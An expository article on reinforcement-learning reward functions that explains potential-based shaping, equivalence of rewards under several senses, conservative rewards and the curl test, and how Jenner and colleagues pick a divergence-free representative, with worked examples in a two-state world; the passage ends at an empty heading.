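# Choosing one reward function from many equivalent ones: potential shaping, divergence-free rewards and safe normalisation

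## What a reward function says, and when two of them say the same

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can over time. The reward function assigns a number, called the reward, to each step the agent can take. Engineers use reward functions to specify what they want from a system that makes many decisions in a row, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot.

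Different reward functions can express the same preferences. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither do some less obvious changes. This makes reward functions hard to compare, because two that look very different can lead to identical behaviour, while two that differ only slightly can lead to opposite behaviour. A natural remedy is a rule that picks one standard member from each family of equivalent reward functions. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proposed such a rule in *Calculus on MDPs*. It selects what they call the divergence-free reward, an idea they took from vector calculus and from the way physicists handle a similar redundancy.

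### Basic definitions

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has six ingredients:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each transition, that is, for each combination of state, action and next state;
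- a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for behaviour. For each state it gives the probability of taking each action. A trajectory is one possible history, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, here without end. (A task that does end fits the same mould if its last state loops back to itself for ever with reward 0.) The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with one more factor of γ for each step of delay:

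G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Policies and transitions can both involve chance, so a policy usually produces a distribution of trajectories. Its expected return is the average return over that distribution. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also require it to choose a best action in every state, including states it never visits.

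Many textbooks let the reward depend only on the state and the action. Replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states preserves every policy's expected return, but Skalse and Abate point out that this holds only for the transition probabilities used in the average. The definition here keeps the next state because the two rewards can give the same policy different expected returns under other probabilities.

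### A world with two states

A small example with two states, A and B, and a discount of 1/2 is enough to try out most of the ideas that follow. In each state the agent chooses whether to stay or move to the other, and the outcome is deterministic. The four transitions are AA, AB, BA and BB. The reward is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for the others, so the reward function, written in that order, is (0, 1, 0, 0).

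Suppose the agent starts in A. If it always stays there, it never earns anything and its return is 0. If it goes to B and stays, it earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so its return is 1. If it alternates between the two states, it earns 1 at every other step, and the return is

1 + 0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

Alternating is the only optimal policy. The best action from B is also to go back to A, which adds a step of delay and gives a return of 2/3.

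### Where learned rewards come from

For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers try to infer one from data. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's policy. This requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. The simplest is that the agent behaves optimally. Another common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return available after that action and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Neither assumption describes people very well, and even if one of them held exactly, the data would not single out one reward function. For example, the reward (0, 1, 0, −2) adds a penalty for staying in B, but alternating is still the only optimal policy, so someone observing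 an optimal agent cannot tell this reward from the original. A Boltzmann-rational agent would behave differently under the two rewards. With β = 1, such an agent in B would stay there about 42% of the time under the original reward and about 9% of the time under the new one.

The other main source of data is comparison. A person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, or, with a chatbot, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a network, the reward model, to give scores that fit these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ it puts the probability that the person prefers the second at

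exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₂ − G₁))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns, scaled by β. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and the probability of preferring the option with the higher return approaches 1 as the gap widens. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula and calls it Boltzmann noise. In the two-state world with β = 1, a person who judges by the original reward would have about a 58% chance of preferring alternating to going to B and staying there, because the returns differ by only 1/3. The same person would have about a 79% chance of preferring alternating to always staying in A.

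### Four senses of "the same preferences"

Two reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal but rank nearly all other behaviour differently. The phrase "the same preferences" therefore needs a precise definition. At least four are in use, listed here from weakest to strictest.

Two rewards can be equivalent in the sense that they have the **same optimal policies**. This is all that matters to someone who will compute an optimal policy and use it in the same environment. The rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −2) are equivalent in this sense.

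Two rewards have the **same policy ordering** if they rank all policies alike by expected return. They then have the same optimal policies, but as Skalse and Abate note, rewards with the same optimal policies can have different policy orderings. For example, the penalised reward lowers the return of going to B and staying from 1 to −1, which is below the 0 for never leaving A, so these two suboptimal policies swap places. This matters in practice because a learning algorithm often stops short of the optimum, and the ordering determines which suboptimal policies the reward favours. The ordering also depends on the environment, so two rewards that agree may stop agreeing if the transition probabilities or the discount change.

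**Same ranking of lotteries over trajectories.** Under this condition, the two rewards must rank all lotteries alike by average return, where a lottery is any probability distribution over trajectories with a common starting state. Each policy produces one of these lotteries, so agreement on lotteries implies agreement on policies. The ranking orders single trajectories and also fixes how far apart their returns are relative to one another. Starting from A, going to B and staying there has return 1, which is also the average return of a lottery that gives alternating (return 4/3) with probability 3/4 and staying in A (return 0) with probability 1/4. Any other reward with the same ranking of lotteries must therefore also place going to B and staying there three quarters of the way from staying in A to alternating. Skalse and Abate prove the general result by matching every other trajectory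 to a mixture of the two with the lowest and highest returns. They conclude that the returns under the two rewards can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result about utility, applied to returns.

In the two-state world, agreement on policies and agreement on lotteries are equivalent because the agent controls every transition. They can differ when a transition depends on chance. Suppose the agent has a third action in A, a fair coin toss that sends it to A or to B. One reward function gives 1 if the coin sends it to B and 0 otherwise, another gives 1/2 either way, and both match the original elsewhere. Every policy has the same expected return under both. However, if the first toss leads to B and the agent stays there, the return is 1 under the first reward function, the same as for walking to B and staying, but only 1/2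 under the second. No policy can guarantee that trajectory, because no policy controls the coin, so the two reward functions order policies identically but rank lotteries differently.

**Same predicted choice probabilities.** For every pair of trajectories with the same start, the two rewards give the same Bradley–Terry probability, with the same β. The formula can be solved for the difference in returns, so the two rewards must agree exactly on every such difference, and therefore also on how they rank lotteries. Rewards that rank lotteries the same way can still predict different probabilities, because they can differ in scale. Doubling the reward to (0, 2, 0, 0) leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged but raises the predicted probability of preferring alternating over going to B and staying from 58% to about 66%. The two rewards must be compared at the same β because only the product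 of β and the return enters the formula, so halving β while doubling the reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

How precisely these probabilities determine the reward depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues show that if the data cover trajectory fragments of any length, including a single transition compared with an empty fragment, the probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons of whole, infinite trajectories leave more reward functions possible. Below, predicted choice probabilities are for whole trajectories with a common start unless another kind of comparison is specified, and every claim of equivalence specifies the sense it relies on.

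### Gauge freedom

Even whole trajectories and exact choice probabilities do not determine a unique reward function. Adding 1 to all four rewards in the example raises every return by 2. The differences between returns stay the same, and so do all four kinds of preference. This is the simplest case of potential shaping, a family of reward changes built from a number assigned to each state.

Physicists have long dealt with redundancy of this kind. Classical mechanics can describe a moving system by a single function, the Lagrangian L, which depends on the system's configuration q (the positions of its parts), its velocities and time. For many systems, L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Adding up L over time along a path gives a number called the action (unrelated to an agent's actions). Physical motion makes the action stationary, meaning that if the two ends of the path are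 held fixed, a very small change to the path in between leaves the action unchanged to first order. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, introduces the action as the quantity that physical motion minimises, although a stationary value need not be a minimum.

Now take any function F of configuration and time, and add its total rate of change along the path, dF/dt, to the Lagrangian. Integrating a rate of change gives back the function at the two ends, so the new action S′ is

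S′ = S + F(at the end) − F(at the start).

All the paths being compared have the same endpoints, so their actions all shift by the same amount and a stationary path stays stationary. Durham University's notes give this proof that the equations of motion do not change. For example, measuring a ball's height from sea level instead of from the floor adds a constant to its potential energy. This changes the Lagrangian but not how the ball falls.

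A gauge freedom is a freedom to change a description without changing anything it describes. A gauge fixing is a rule that settles the choice, such as "measure height from sea level". Giaquinta, in *On the dynamical equivalence of Lagrangians*, connects the freedom to add dF/dt to a Lagrangian with the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism.

Jenner and colleagues set the two subjects side by side as follows.

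| In reinforcement learning | In mechanics |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Lagrangian |
| Return of a trajectory | Action of a path |
| Set of states | Space of possible configurations |
| Trajectory that an optimal policy takes | Path that the system really follows |
| Potential shaping | Gauge transformation (adding dF/dt) |

Because F may depend on time, copying the construction into reinforcement learning gives a form of shaping whose potentials change over time. Other researchers had already found this form by a different method. A further variant gives potentials that depend on the agent's actions.

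Jenner and colleagues call the analogy with classical mechanics far from perfect. Physical time is continuous, but an agent's time usually comes in steps, so sums replace integrals and some results, such as the Euler–Lagrange equations that give the motion in mechanics, do not carry over as easily. Mechanics also fixes both ends of the path, while an agent chooses where it goes and its trajectory may never end. The argument still works if the potential is bounded, because discounting then shrinks the term from the far end towards zero. Finally, classical mechanics is deterministic, whereas transitions and policies in reinforcement learning are often random, so the agent maximises an average over many trajectories instead of following one.

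## Why potential shaping leaves preferences unchanged

Potential shaping begins with a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number. To the reward of every transition it adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Jenner and colleagues call the added term the gradient of Φ, written grad Φ. The usual gradient of Φ along an edge of a graph is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and theirs differs only in multiplying Φ(s′) by γ.

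Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced potential shaping to solve a problem with adding rewards to guide an agent. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an agent may rarely find it, so engineers add small rewards along the way. The agent may then learn to collect these and never finish the task. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

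Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each step gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the rider can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. Potential shaping instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gets a bonus of 3, but a step back now gets an extra −3, so the round trip gives −2, as it did before any bonus was added.

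### The telescoping sum

With discounting, the shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its counterpart from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends remain:

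γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Suppose γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, meaning its values all lie between two fixed numbers. The first term then shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping adds exactly −Φ(s₀) to the return of an infinite trajectory. The returns of all trajectories starting from the same state therefore change by the same amount.

In the two-state world, suppose Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0. The shaping term is then (−1, −2, 1, 0), and adding it to the original reward (0, 1, 0, 0) gives (−1, −1, 1, 0). The reward for moving from A to B changes from 1 to −1, and the reward for moving back changes from 0 to 1, but all returns from A fall by the same amount, 2.

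| Behaviour from A | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 0 | −2 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | −1 |
| Alternate | 4/3 | −2/3 |

Shifting all returns from the same start by the same amount preserves all four kinds of preference. The differences between these returns don't change, so neither do the Bradley–Terry probabilities for whole trajectories or the ranking of lotteries. Every policy's expected return falls by the average of Φ over the starting states, which no policy can influence, so the policy ordering and the optimal policies also stay the same. None of this depends on the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics, provided the discount in the shaping term matches the discount in the return.

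Potential shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories that start in different states. Before shaping, alternating from A has a return of 4/3 and alternating from B has a return of 2/3. After shaping, the returns are −2/3 and 2/3, so alternating from B has the higher return. Skalse and colleagues let people compare trajectories with different starting states, so they count a potential as harmless to such comparisons only if it has the same value at all of those states.

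The shaping reward around a loop can be nonzero even though its terms telescope. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common statement that it is zero. Going from A to B and back collects −2 + 1/2 = −3/2 in shaping reward, and staying in A for two steps also collects −3/2. For other potentials, a loop's shaping reward can even be positive, but the agent cannot gain by choosing the loop over another route that takes equally long and ends in the same place.

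If a trajectory stops after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds this term at about 4% of the largest potential for a navigation task with a 324-step limit and a discount of 0.99. Tasks that end in a terminal state need a separate condition on that state's potential.

### What happens to values, and to learning

Klassen's slides also give a proof that works state by state. The best expected return after an action, Q(s, a), satisfies the Bellman equation

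Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) to the reward inside the average and subtract it from the maximum. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Shaping thus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the best action remains the best. The same shift applies to the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for one reward is nearly optimal for the other, by the same margin.

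This suggests a helpful potential. If Φ(s) is the best expected return from s, the best value in every state becomes zero. In the two-state world those returns are 4/3 from A and 2/3 from B, and the shaped reward is (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3). Both optimal moves now have reward 0 and both mistakes have a negative reward, so an agent can find the optimal policy by looking one step ahead. In practice the agent is still trying to learn the best returns, so a designer has to guess them. Ng, Harada and Russell based their guesses on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed, and reported substantial reductions in learning time.

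Shaping can change how fast an agent learns without changing which behaviour is best. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values Q(s, a) and corrects it after each step. If one learner receives shaped rewards and starts with a table of zeros, and another receives the original rewards and starts with each Q(s, a) set to Φ(s), they make the same choices as long as both have the same experience and choose by comparing values within a state. Under these conditions, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. The equivalence need not hold for learners that use neural networks.

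### Constant rewards and changing potentials

Adding the same number c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. A potential with the same value Φ in every state has the gradient γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ, which equals c when

Φ = c/(γ − 1).

For c = 1 and γ = 1/2, the potential is −2 everywhere and the returns rise by 2, as in the earlier example that added 1 to all four rewards. This relies on trajectories that never end, because in a task with a final state, a constant reward also changes the value of finishing early.

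The potential may also change over time. If Φ(s, t) is the potential of state s at step t, the shaping term is γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), and the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀, 0) if the potentials stay within fixed bounds. The potential used when the agent arrives in a state must equal the one used when it leaves. Bahrpeyma points out that software can easily break this condition. Many learning algorithms store transitions and reuse them later, and the terms no longer cancel if the program updates the potential used on arrival but keeps the old one for departure.

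If the potential also depends on the action, the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀). This shift varies with the agent's first action, so to keep the original preferences, the agent has to correct for it when selecting an action.

### Conservative rewards

In physics, a force field is conservative if the work it does between two points does not depend on the path. Jenner and colleagues extend this idea to infinite trajectories, which have no end point. They call a reward function conservative if any two infinite trajectories with the same starting state have the same return. The gradient of a bounded potential is conservative by the telescoping argument.

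The converse is also true. Every bounded conservative reward is the gradient of a bounded potential, and its returns supply the potential. For each state s, pick any infinite trajectory that starts there and set

Φ(s) = −(return of that trajectory).

The choice of trajectory makes no difference, because the reward is conservative. For any transition from s to s′, we can therefore choose the trajectory from s that makes this transition and then follows the one chosen for s′. Its return is R(s, a, s′) plus γ times the return from s′. Since −Φ(s) is the return from s, this gives −Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), or R(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as required. If rewards are at most C in absolute value, returns are at most C/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so Φ is bounded too.

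Applying the recipe to the reward (−1, −2, 1, 0) gives the potential used above. Every trajectory from A has return −2 and every trajectory from B has return 0, so Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0. The original reward (0, 1, 0, 0) is not conservative, because its returns from A include 0, 1 and 4/3.

A potential is always bounded when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many, an unbounded potential can change which policy is best. Jenner and colleagues give an example in which the states are the integers and the agent starts at 0 and moves outwards forever, either through 1, 2, 3 and so on or through −1, −2, −3 and so on. If γ is 1/2 and each step has reward 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side, the returns are 2 and 0, so this reward favours the positive side.

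This reward is nevertheless the gradient of a potential. One such potential Φ is 0 at zero and all negative integers, then doubles and adds 2 at each step, giving 2, 6, 14 and 30 at 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the step from 2 to 3, for example, the gradient is 14/2 − 6 = 1, as required. Along the positive integers, Φ grows as fast as γ^T shrinks, so γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches 2 instead of 0. Other potentials have the same gradient, but none is bounded on both the positive and negative integers, because −Φ(0) would then have to equal two different returns.

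The example also shows why the definition uses infinite trajectories. Jenner and colleagues consider a weaker condition, that any two finite trajectories with the same start, end and length have the same return. In the integer world only one path leads from one state to another, so every reward meets this condition, even one that favours one side. The two conditions are equivalent if some state has a transition to itself and every other state is within a fixed number of steps of it.

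### The curl test

Using the definition to check whether a reward is conservative would mean comparing infinitely many infinite trajectories. Vector calculus has a local test, the curl, which is zero everywhere for a conservative field. The version for rewards uses pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end, which Jenner and colleagues call diamonds. The curl of a diamond is the discounted reward along its first path minus that along its second.

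Ignoring the order of the two paths, the two-state world has four diamonds that compare different paths. The table lists their curls under the original reward and the shaped reward from above.

| Paths compared | Curl for (0, 1, 0, 0) | Curl for (−1, −1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A–A–A and A–B–A | −1 | −1 |
| A–A–B and A–B–B | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| B–A–A and B–B–A | 0 | 0 |
| B–A–B and B–B–B | 1/2 | 1/2 |

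The columns agree because the shaping term adds the same amount to both paths of a diamond, so its curl is zero. Rewards with different curls therefore cannot be related by potential shaping.

A reward with zero curl is not always conservative. In a fork, for example, one action leads from the starting state to a left state and another leads to a right state, and the agent then stays for ever in the state it reaches. No two different two-step paths have the same start and end, so every reward has zero curl. But a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for everything else gives the two trajectories different returns, so it is not conservative. Similarly, in vector calculus, a field with zero curl may not be conservative if its region has a hole.

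Jenner and colleagues prove that the test suffices when any two transitions out of the same state can lead to a common state in one more step. They call such a graph diamond-complete. The fork is not diamond-complete, but any graph in which the agent can undo each move in one step is, because both moves can lead back to the state where they began.

The proof fills the space between two infinite trajectories with diamonds. The first transitions of the two trajectories form the top of one diamond, and further diamonds go underneath, row by row. When the curls are added up with the appropriate discounts, each inner edge appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. After N rows, the sum equals the difference between the two returns so far, plus at most 2N rewards along the bottom edge, each multiplied by γ^N. Their total goes to zero as N grows, so if all the curls are zero, the two returns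 are equal.

### The only additive change that is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping is the only kind of added term that is safe for all transition probabilities and rewards. For any term F that is not potential shaping, there are transition probabilities and a reward R for which optimising R + F leads to a policy that is not optimal for R.

The penalty of 2 for staying in B, F = (0, 0, 0, −2), for example, leaves the optimal policy of the original reward unchanged, but it changes the optimal policy of the reward (0, 0, 0, 1). Under that reward, the best behaviour is to go to B and stay there. Adding F gives (0, 0, 0, −1), under which it is best to avoid staying in B.

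Bahrpeyma warns that the theorem does not require all useful shaping to be based on potentials. The theorem rules out other terms only for a designer who needs a guarantee under all dynamics. Someone who knows more about the environment may have other safe options.

The original theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, an agent moves between neighbouring squares, and the designer may be unsure only about where the walls are or how often the agent slips at random. Jenner and colleagues asked whether potential shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer has such partial knowledge.

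A transition graph represents the knowledge by listing the allowed transitions. An MDP is compatible with the graph if every transition missing from the list has probability zero. The listed transitions can have any probabilities, including zero. A term F is optimality-preserving if R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every reward R in every compatible MDP.

The new theorem applies when the graph has distinguishing actions. This means that whenever a state has allowed transitions to two different states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second, so some compatible MDP lets the agent choose between them. Under this condition, Jenner and colleagues prove that a bounded term is optimality-preserving exactly when it is conservative, and so exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential. The graph of all conceivable transitions that Ng,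 Harada and Russell used is a special case if there are at least two actions.

Some condition of this sort is necessary because, if every state offers only one action, there is only one policy, and it stays optimal whatever term is added to the reward.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with four conditions on F that are equivalent when each has to hold in every compatible MDP and for every reward R:

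- R and R + F order all policies alike;
- R and R + F have the same optimal policies;
- every policy is optimal under F alone;
- in every reachable state, all available actions have the same best expected return under F.

The first condition implies the second. To get from the second to the third, let R be zero everywhere. All policies are optimal under the zero reward, so they must all be optimal under F. If all policies are optimal under F, they have the same expected return under F, so adding F to any other reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which gives the first condition. The fourth condition restates the third for each state separately.

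For a single pair of rewards, the second condition is weaker than the first. The two conditions are equivalent when the added term must be safe for every reward.

Now suppose that F meets these conditions. Jenner and colleagues first show that F cannot depend on the action. If two actions could both lead from s to s′ but had different rewards under F, one action would be better than the other in an MDP where both always lead there, which would violate the fourth condition.

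Next, take two infinite trajectories from the same state and choose deterministic dynamics in which each action on them leads to the state that follows it. If the same action in a state would have to lead to two different next states, use a different action for one of them. This does not change the return, since F does not depend on the action. Every action is optimal under F, so the value of the starting state equals the first reward on either trajectory plus γ times the value of the next state. Repeating this step indefinitely shows that this value equals the return of each trajectory. The two returns are therefore equal, so F is conservative.

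This construction needs enough actions to separate all the successors of a state. If a trajectory leaves a state for three different states at different times, but that state has only two actions, no fixed dynamics can produce the trajectory with certainty. Changing the dynamics of one action in one state at a time avoids this requirement. In any compatible MDP, each state has a value V(s) under F that is the same for all policies. If we change where a single action a leads from a state s, a policy that always takes another action in s keeps the same values. Since all policies share the same values both before and after the change, V stays the same.

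The new dynamics can make a lead to any allowed next state s′ for certain, in which case V(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). F is then the gradient of the potential −V. (A state with only one possible successor needs no change, because the equation already holds there.)

### Two rewards that agree under all dynamics

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that "any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies" without further assumptions about the MDP. Even so, two rewards can order policies alike under all dynamics when they differ by more than potential shaping and a positive scale factor.

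Let a be an action that can lead from a state s₀ to two other states, s₁ and s₂, and let ε be a number between 0 and 1. The first reward is 1 if a leads from s₀ to s₁, ε if a leads from s₀ to s₂, and 0 for every other transition. The second reward is the same but with 1 and ε swapped.

Suppose taking a in s₀ leads to s₁ with probability p₁ and to s₂ with probability p₂. Each time the agent does this, it receives p₁ + εp₂ on average under the first reward and εp₁ + p₂ under the second. It receives nothing anywhere else. A policy's expected return is therefore one of these averages multiplied by N, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s₀. Both averages are positive unless p₁ and p₂ are both zero, in which case all returns are zero. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way under any dynamics.

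No combination of shaping and scaling turns one reward function into the other. Staying put in any state has reward 0 under both, so the shaping term for staying put, (γ − 1)Φ(s), must be 0. The potential is therefore zero everywhere, which leaves only scaling by a factor c. That factor would have to satisfy ε = c and 1 = cε, which is impossible when ε is below 1.

The theorems of 1999 and 2022 still hold because they concern a term that must be safe to add to every reward. The term here is the difference between the two rewards, F = ε − 1 for the outcome s₁ and 1 − ε for s₂. Adding F to the first reward is harmless, but adding it to the zero reward breaks ties between policies, so it is not optimality-preserving. Adding F to the first reward twice can also change which actions are worth taking. With ε = 0.1, the rewards for the two outcomes go from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1) and then to (−0.8,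 1.9). If action a always leads to s₁, it is worth taking under the first two rewards but should be avoided under the third.

For fixed dynamics, two rewards order policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution, a result that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates from earlier work by Skalse and Abate. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their expected value the same. The pair above differs in this way, but the scale factor depends on the dynamics. For ε = 0.1, the factor from the first reward to the second is about 0.34 if s₁ has probability 0.8 and s₂ has probability 0.2, and about 2.9 if the probabilities are swapped.

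The two rewards do rank some lotteries over trajectories differently, because they differ by more than potential shaping and positive scaling. Skalse and colleagues proved that the ranking of these lotteries determines a reward up to those two changes, leaving aside transitions the agent can never reach. Here a trajectory that goes through s₁ once and earns nothing afterwards is better than one through s₂ under the first reward and worse under the second. As with the coin toss, no policy controls which trajectory happens, but a person comparing them would tend to choose differently under the two rewards.

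## How the divergence-free reward is found

In the two-state world a reward function is a list of four numbers, so it is a point in a four-dimensional space. The shaping terms form a plane through the origin, because the two values Φ(A) and Φ(B) determine them. Adding every shaping term to a reward R gives a parallel plane through R, which is R's equivalence class. Jenner and colleagues choose the point of that plane closest to the origin. The line from the origin to this point is perpendicular to the plane, and a reward is perpendicular to all shaping terms exactly when its divergence is zero, so the chosen point is the divergence-free reward in R's class.

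### Weights and inner products

"Closest" and "perpendicular" only have a meaning once there is a way to multiply two rewards together. Give every allowed transition t a positive weight w(t) and every state s a positive weight ν(s). The inner product of two rewards R and Q is

⟨R, Q⟩ = Σ w(t) R(t) Q(t), summed over transitions,

and the inner product of two potentials Φ and Ψ is

⟨Φ, Ψ⟩ = Σ ν(s) Φ(s) Ψ(s), summed over states.

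Two rewards are orthogonal (perpendicular) if their inner product is zero. The norm ‖R‖, the length of R, is the square root of ⟨R, R⟩. Impossible transitions are left out of the graph rather than given weight zero, because with weight zero, a reward that was nonzero only on such a transition would have length zero.

Jenner and colleagues keep the weights explicit, even though one could set them all to 1 when there are finitely many states, because "equal weights" has no fixed meaning when states are continuous. For instance, weights spread evenly over a car's speed are not spread evenly over its kinetic energy, although either number describes the same state.

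### The divergence

In vector calculus, the divergence of a field at a point measures how much more flows out than in. It is not obvious where the discount belongs in a version for rewards, so Jenner and colleagues start from the relation between divergence and gradient. Integration by parts moves a derivative from one factor of a product to the other and changes the sign. In the language of inner products, the divergence is the negative adjoint of the gradient. They take this as the definition: div R is the one potential for which

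⟨R, grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩ for every potential Φ.

An explicit formula follows from writing out the left-hand side, which is the sum of w(t) R(t) [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] over all transitions. Now collect everything that multiplies Φ at one particular state s. Each transition out of s contributes −w(t)R(t), and each transition into s contributes γw(t)R(t). On the right-hand side, Φ(s) has the factor −ν(s)(div R)(s). The two must match, so

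(div R)(s) = [Σ w(t)R(t) over transitions out of s − γ Σ w(t)R(t) over transitions into s] / ν(s).

A transition from s to itself appears in both sums. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) with all weights equal to 1, the divergence is

- at A: (0 + 1) − ½(0 + 0) = 1;
- at B: (0 + 0) − ½(1 + 0) = −1/2.

Taking the gradient of a potential and then the divergence of the result gives another potential. This combined operation is the Laplacian, Δ = div grad. In the example,

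(ΔΦ)(A) = −1.5Φ(A) + Φ(B) and (ΔΦ)(B) = Φ(A) − 1.5Φ(B).

### Every reward splits in two

The central theorem says that every reward on a finite graph is the sum of a divergence-free reward and a gradient,

R = R′ + grad Φ with div R′ = 0,

that R′ is unique, and that the two parts are orthogonal.

The divergence-free rewards are exactly the rewards orthogonal to all shaping terms. A reward Q is orthogonal to every shaping term if ⟨Q, grad Φ⟩ = 0 for every potential Φ. By the definition of divergence, this means ⟨div Q, Φ⟩ = 0 for every Φ. Taking Φ = div Q shows that div Q has length zero, so it must be zero everywhere. In a finite-dimensional space, any vector splits in exactly one way into a part inside a given subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The shaping terms form a subspace, so every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a divergence-free reward.

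Each equivalence class has only one divergence-free reward, which Jenner and colleagues write as C(R). If a class had two, their difference would be a shaping term and also orthogonal to every shaping term, including itself. Its length would then be zero, so the two rewards would be identical.

To find it, take the divergence of both sides of the equation. R′ drops out and leaves

ΔΦ = div R,

one linear equation per state. In the example the equations are −1.5Φ(A) + Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) − 1.5Φ(B) = −1/2, with the solution Φ(A) = −0.8 and Φ(B) = −0.2. Subtracting the gradient of this potential gives the representative.

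| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| grad Φ | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Representative C(R) | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The rewards out of A now add up to −0.1, half of the −0.2 that comes in. The rewards out of B add up to 0.1, half of the 0.2 that comes in. Subtracting grad Φ is the same as shaping with the potential −Φ, so all returns from A fall by 0.8 and all returns from B fall by 0.2. Starting from A, staying there now has return −0.8, going to B and staying there has 0.2, and alternating between the two has 8/15, or about 0.53.

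The shaped reward (−1, −1, 1, 0) from the previous section has divergence (−2, 1.5). Solving the equations gives Φ = (1.2, −0.2), and subtracting the gradient of Φ from the reward gives the same representative, (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1).

The theorem shows that grad Φ is unique, but different potentials can have the same gradient. Without discounting, adding a constant to Φ doesn't change its gradient. Jenner and colleagues prove that Φ is also unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop. If two potentials have the same gradient, their difference D satisfies D(s) = γD(s′) along every transition. Applying this around a loop of k steps from s back to s gives D(s) = γᵏD(s), so D(s) = 0. Under these conditions, the Laplacian is invertible and Φ = Δ⁻¹(div R).

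The loop condition is stricter than necessary. If D is zero on a loop, it is also zero at every state from which the agent can reach that loop. In a finite graph where every state has an outgoing transition, the agent can always reach a loop. For example, the starting state of the fork in the previous section lies on no loop but leads to one. With γ = 1/2, unit weights and a reward of 1 for going left, the only solution for Φ is −0.5 at the start, 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. The representative gives 0.25 at every step if the agent goes left and −0.25 at every step if it goes right. The returns are 1/2 and −1/2, which still differ by 1.

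### The smallest reward in the class

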